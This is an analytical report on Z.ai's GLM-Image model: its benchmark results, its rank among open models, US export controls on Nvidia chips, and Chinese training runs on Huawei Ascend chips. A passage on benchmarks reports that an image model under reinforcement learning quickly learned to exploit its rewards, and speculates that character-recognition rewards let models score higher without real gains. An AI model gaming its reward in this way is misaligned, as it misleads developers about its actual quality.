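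Older benchmarks are also poor at separating good models from mediocre ones. GPT Image 1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image all score between 0.533 and 0.546 on the English part of OneIG-Bench, but they score 52.4, 23.8 and 43.8 on the easy questions in BizGenEval. The CVTG-2K team has added a harder version of its benchmark, CVTG-Hard.

LongText-Bench has a related weakness, since it checks a picture's wording but not its appearance. *Boogu-Image-0.1* found that the fast version of its model left visible flaws in dense layouts but still scored highly, and therefore recommends using the benchmark alongside human ratings. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) likewise treats it as a test of transcription, not of overall visual quality.

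Z.ai's training may have widened the gap, though this is conjecture. Z.ai rewarded both halves of GLM-Image for text that a character-recognition model could read, and CVTG-2K scores images in much the same way. A model trained this way can learn to score higher without improving in ways that people would notice. HiDream.ai also used character-recognition accuracy as a reward, and its model scores high on CVTG-2K but poorly on UltraText Bench.

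In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in another image model. When they applied reinforcement learning to all 40 denoising steps, the model quickly learned to exploit the rewards, and its pictures deteriorated within a few iterations. Training on only some of the steps, mostly early ones, slowed the problem. Their result shows that the failure is possible, but not that it happened to GLM-Image. Finding out would require comparing the model's pictures from before and after its reinforcement learning.

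Test settings could also have lowered GLM-Image's scores. Z.ai recommends having a language model rewrite and expand prompts before GLM-Image receives them. BizGenEval used the default settings in each developer's documentation or API, which may not have included this step. GLM-Image scored 0.0 and 0.4 on the benchmark's knowledge questions. Rewriting would probably help most with these, because their prompts deliberately leave out facts that the picture should contain, such as which of two catalysts works faster.

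Prompt rewriting is less likely to explain the text scores. Those prompts already contain the exact words to be drawn, and the published example puts them in quotation marks, as GLM-Image's glyph encoder requires. Half the prompts in Qwen-Image-Bench are short, so expanding them might have improved GLM-Image's pictures. But the improvement would have to be very large to bring its score of 2.40 close to Qwen-Image-2512's 5.45.

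### Its standing since release

GLM-Image led open models other than Ovis-Image on CVTG-2K for about four months. In May 2026 HiDream.ai reported scores of 0.9128 for its 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9222 for a version with more than 200 billion parameters. The smaller model beats GLM-Image by only about one word in 830, too little to show that it is better at this task. Its lead is clearer on long English passages, where it scores 0.979 on LongText-Bench against GLM-Image's 0.952.

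GLM-Image kept its position in Chinese slightly longer. HiDream.ai's smaller model scored 0.978, just short of GLM-Image's 0.979, but a version of Boogu-Image reached 0.985 in July. TextCrafter, the paper that introduced CVTG-2K, also reports that its method for improving text in existing models outperforms GLM-Image on LongText-Bench when applied to Qwen-Image.

GLM-Image's rank in late 2026 is hard to establish because newer comparisons often leave it out. UltraText Bench, published in October, covers 24 model configurations but not GLM-Image. The highest-scoring open model on that benchmark is Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, with 77.89, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scores 99.35. The papers on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and LLaDA-Image do include GLM-Image, but they only repeat its score of 48.19 from Qwen-Image-Bench.

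Public preference rankings, in which people vote between pictures from two unnamed models, offer little help in comparing GLM-Image with its rivals. HiDream-O1-Image entered the ranking run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in eighth place in May 2026. The firm named Z-Image Turbo, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] as the open models that HiDream-O1-Image had overtaken, and did not mention GLM-Image.

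## Later training on Chinese chips and the export-control debate

Z.ai had stronger reasons than most Chinese AI companies to try Huawei's chips. In January 2025 a rule in the Federal Register (2025) put Zhipu and nine affiliates on the Entity List, on the grounds that their AI research advances China's military modernisation. Anyone supplying them with items subject to US export rules, including Nvidia's data-centre chips, needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

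### US and Chinese limits on Nvidia chips

The day before Z.ai released GLM-Image, the US government eased its chip export rules for other Chinese buyers. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials judge applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips to China case by case.

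Chips qualify if their "total processing performance" is below 21,000. This measure multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16-bit precision the ceiling is about 1,300 trillion operations a second, roughly four times the peak Huawei claims for the Ascend 910B. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and a US laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

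The change didn't let Z.ai buy H200s or rent them from a Chinese cloud company that had bought some. It excludes transactions prohibited by end-user controls such as the Entity List, and it requires buyers to stop blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely.

Few chips reached anyone else at first. In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing also restricted imports, allowing the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and under case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

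Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them and no longer included such sales in its forecasts, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The United States also restricted the use of American chips through data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding export controls by using chips remotely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 570 chips at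 the January ceiling.

This rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

### Reactions to GLM-Image

Z.ai presented GLM-Image as proof that Chinese hardware and software could train advanced multimodal models. Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* called the release a milestone for Huawei, because no other major Chinese AI company had advertised successful training on domestic chips. It described the model as a sign of growing reliance on those chips and noted that Washington had issued the new H200 criteria only hours earlier.

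Zhipu's shares had risen more than 80% since the company listed on 8 January. That figure includes the days before GLM-Image came out, so it doesn't measure investors' response to the model. Invezz attributed the rise to general enthusiasm for China's AI industry and chip ambitions.

DeepLearning.AI made the most specific criticism, that figures on scale and cost were missing. Few named analysts discussed GLM-Image itself, and most of the relevant expert comment is about Chinese chips in general.

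### Larger training runs

In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, although running finished models on them was common. The article, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), also reported that a growing number of laboratories were experimenting with moving earlier stages of training to Chinese hardware.

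Evidence about those efforts varies in quality. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) relies on a social media post by the Shenzhen government. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), which covers Meituan and ByteDance, is an article in the state-run Global Times. China Telecom has published its own technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

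| Model | Parameters | Reported work on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Not stated | "Full training" | 50,000, maker not named |
| Seed-OSS series (ByteDance) | Not stated | Pre-training | Not stated |
| Xing4.0-29B-A4B (China Telecom) | 29 billion | All training | Ascend, number not stated |
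| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 285 billion | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910C |

Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had built the model but was not among the organisations that post-trained it. They updated all of its parameters, which demands a lot of memory and communication. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the corrections to them and the optimiser's running averages. For 1.6 trillion parameters that comes to about 26 terabytes, which the team would have had to spread across the cluster. But post-training usually involves far less data than pre-training, so the project is only weak evidence that the cluster could have trained the model from scratch.

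LongCat-2.0 would be much stronger evidence if Meituan did all the training on 50,000 domestic chips, about six times as many as China Telecom used. Chi and Xu give no details of the run beyond the size of the cluster and its completion in June. Shen's article lists a preview of LongCat-2.0 among its keywords, so the newspaper probably knew of the model and did not count it among China's top models.

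China Telecom's account is the most useful because it includes much of what Z.ai and Huawei left out. *TeleChat to Xing4* gives the type and number of chips and compares most of the software improvements with a stated baseline.

The largest problem was idle time. Developers often divide a big model's layers between groups of chips, so that each group passes its results to the next. Each batch travels down the line and its corrections travel back up, so the last groups are idle at the start and end of each step, while the first groups wait in between for corrections to return. With p groups and m batches of data, the idle share is

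(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

or 27% for four groups and eight batches. China Telecom instead split every layer across the chips in a SuperPoD, Huawei's name for a cluster with very fast internal links. The chips assemble each layer just before they need it, and only the combined corrections to the weights travel over the slower links between SuperPoDs.

In tests on 1,024 chips, this cut the time for one training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. The engineers also found that several chips were repeating the same calculation while updating the weights. Assigning each calculation to one chip reduced the step to 28.9 seconds. Reordering the calculations in the attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text to each other, cut it to 24.5 seconds.

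These timings allow a rough estimate of the full cluster's speed. Each step processed 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At 24.5 seconds a step, 8,192 chips would process a trillion tokens in about eight and a half days if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. Real clusters lose some speed as they grow, but developers do most pre-training on shorter sequences, which take less computation per token.

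The hardware also influenced the model's design. According to *TeleChat to Xing4*, the Ascend 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other calculations and at moving data to and from memory. China Telecom therefore chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%.

Some media outlets again claimed more than the developer did. Chi and Xu cite media reports that Xing4.1-Preview was "trained entirely" on the 8,192 chips, from pre-training to inference. China Telecom uses that phrase for its 29-billion-parameter model, but in the summary and introduction of its report it says only that it pre-trained the larger Xing4.1-Preview on those chips.

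Xing4.1-Preview seems to be a competitive model. It came joint third for agent tasks and third for coding on lists that the Chinese testing group SuperCLUE published in November, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). But the top agent scores were very close. Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2, and the joint winners, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and a DeepSeek model, scored 96.6. Both winners are "Flash" versions, a label that companies generally give to their lighter models.

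The South China Morning Post's judgement therefore needs updating, but not reversing. Chinese companies have now reported pre-training large, capable language models on domestic chips, but it is debatable whether any of these models is among the country's best. 云鹏 (2026) wrote in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* at the end of November that very few Chinese models with hundreds of billions of parameters had been pre-trained entirely on domestic chips and software. Many more teams had adapted finished models to run on them.

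Chinese chips are best established in running finished models. On 1 December DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve models on Ascend. Chi and Xu report a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token of a reply, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens. Each card earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices.

### GLM-5 and Z.ai's own computing capacity

Z.ai released its flagship language model GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, four weeks after GLM-Image. It is unclear whether the company trained it on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site, attributes to Reuters the claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. The article notes that Z.ai had not confirmed this, but its conclusion presents the use of Chinese hardware as fact.

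There are reasons to doubt that GLM-5 was trained on Ascend chips. In the week of GLM-Image's release, tech360.tv's anonymous source said it was still undecided whether Ascend would work for Z.ai's flagship models. By then, Z.ai had probably finished most of GLM-5's pre-training. GLM-5 was also the highest-ranked open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index at release, so if it were known to have been trained on Ascend, Shen's June statement about China's top models would be wrong.

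The amount of computation involved also makes GLM-Image a poor guide to GLM-5. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this took

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 127 times the illustrative figure for GLM-Image's autoregressive generator. Training the generator would take 1,000 chips six and a half days, while training GLM-5 would take them more than two years. Training GLM-5 in three months would take about 9,000 chips at the same efficiency.

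Z.ai has since acquired clusters of that size. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in July that the company operated several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Part of the new data centre was already running, and Z.ai planned to train its most advanced models there. In August, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Z.ai had switched on more than 50,000 additional Chinese chips to meet inference demand.

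At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the one-gigawatt site could hold about 670,000 chips. Chi and Xu put shipments of data-centre AI chips, including foreign ones, at about 2 million in the first half of 2026. Filling the site would take about a third of that number, so the completed building is probably better evidence of Z.ai's plans than of the chips it has.

### Whether the controls are working

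One argument against export controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Shen attributes the move to domestic hardware partly to the controls and partly to Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. In the same article, Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that relying on local suppliers might slow Chinese laboratories, but that China was building an entire domestic supply chain in the process. 云鹏 argued that tighter restrictions on access to foreign computing had turned domestic chips from a backup plan into a problem the whole industry had to solve.

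Z.ai's history fits this argument. Earlier controls had barred Nvidia's best chips from China, and the Entity List then cut Z.ai off from the weaker ones that other Chinese companies could still buy. A year later, Z.ai announced a model trained at least partly on Huawei's chips. But one company's response can't show how much of the change is due to American policy. Huawei had trained an image generator on Ascend by 2023, and state-owned China Telecom had worked with Ascend for several generations of its models. Beijing also restricted H200 imports after Washington had agreed to license them, which created demand for domestic chips that American controls did not directly cause. Opponents of the controls can reply that Beijing would have been less determined to replace Nvidia if the United States had not shown that it could cut off supplies.

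Supporters of the controls can answer that substitutes exist but remain scarce and harder to use. Their best recent evidence comes from Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, who on 6 December gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Chi and Xu don't report Yan blaming export controls, and AI companies elsewhere also complain of shortages, but the controls are meant to cause this kind of shortage.

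GLM-Image is weak evidence against this view because its generator is small enough to train on a modest cluster. The later runs are a better test, though total parameter counts exaggerate the difference. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so it needs about twice as much computation per token as GLM-Image's 9-billion-parameter generator. It is harder to train because developers must store all 285 billion parameters and keep thousands of chips supplied with data.

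China Telecom's run shows that Chinese chips can now handle that job, but not that China has enough of them. At the pace estimated from the test timings, 8,192 chips would need about eight months to process the 28.5 trillion tokens Z.ai used for GLM-5, even though Xing4.1-Preview does less than half as much computation per token as GLM-5. A company with 50,000 chips could work much faster, which is why more detail about LongCat-2.0 would matter.

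Supporters of selling chips to China accept that substitutes are improving and want to reduce demand for them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

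Much of the dependence such sales would preserve is on software. According to 云鹏, developers who leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have to adapt basic operations, communication between chips and sometimes the model's design. Each team that solves these problems makes the switch easier for the next, especially when it publishes its methods, as China Telecom did. Z.ai contributed to this as a demanding outside user of MindSpore when it trained GLM-Image.

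But Z.ai had no legal way to buy Nvidia chips, so its example can't show whether access to them would have kept it from switching. ByteDance is a better example because it was among the first companies that Beijing allowed to receive H200s, and it has also said it completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. That suggests a company with some access to Nvidia chips will still prepare to do without them, at least when neither government guarantees the supply.

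Opponents of the sales, whom Technopolis News calls "China hawks", wanted to preserve the American lead by denying Chinese laboratories computing power. In their view, H200s would help those laboratories immediately but might not create lasting dependence. Beijing's import licences strengthen their case, because they let China accept the chips it needs for current models and still reserve much of its market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.
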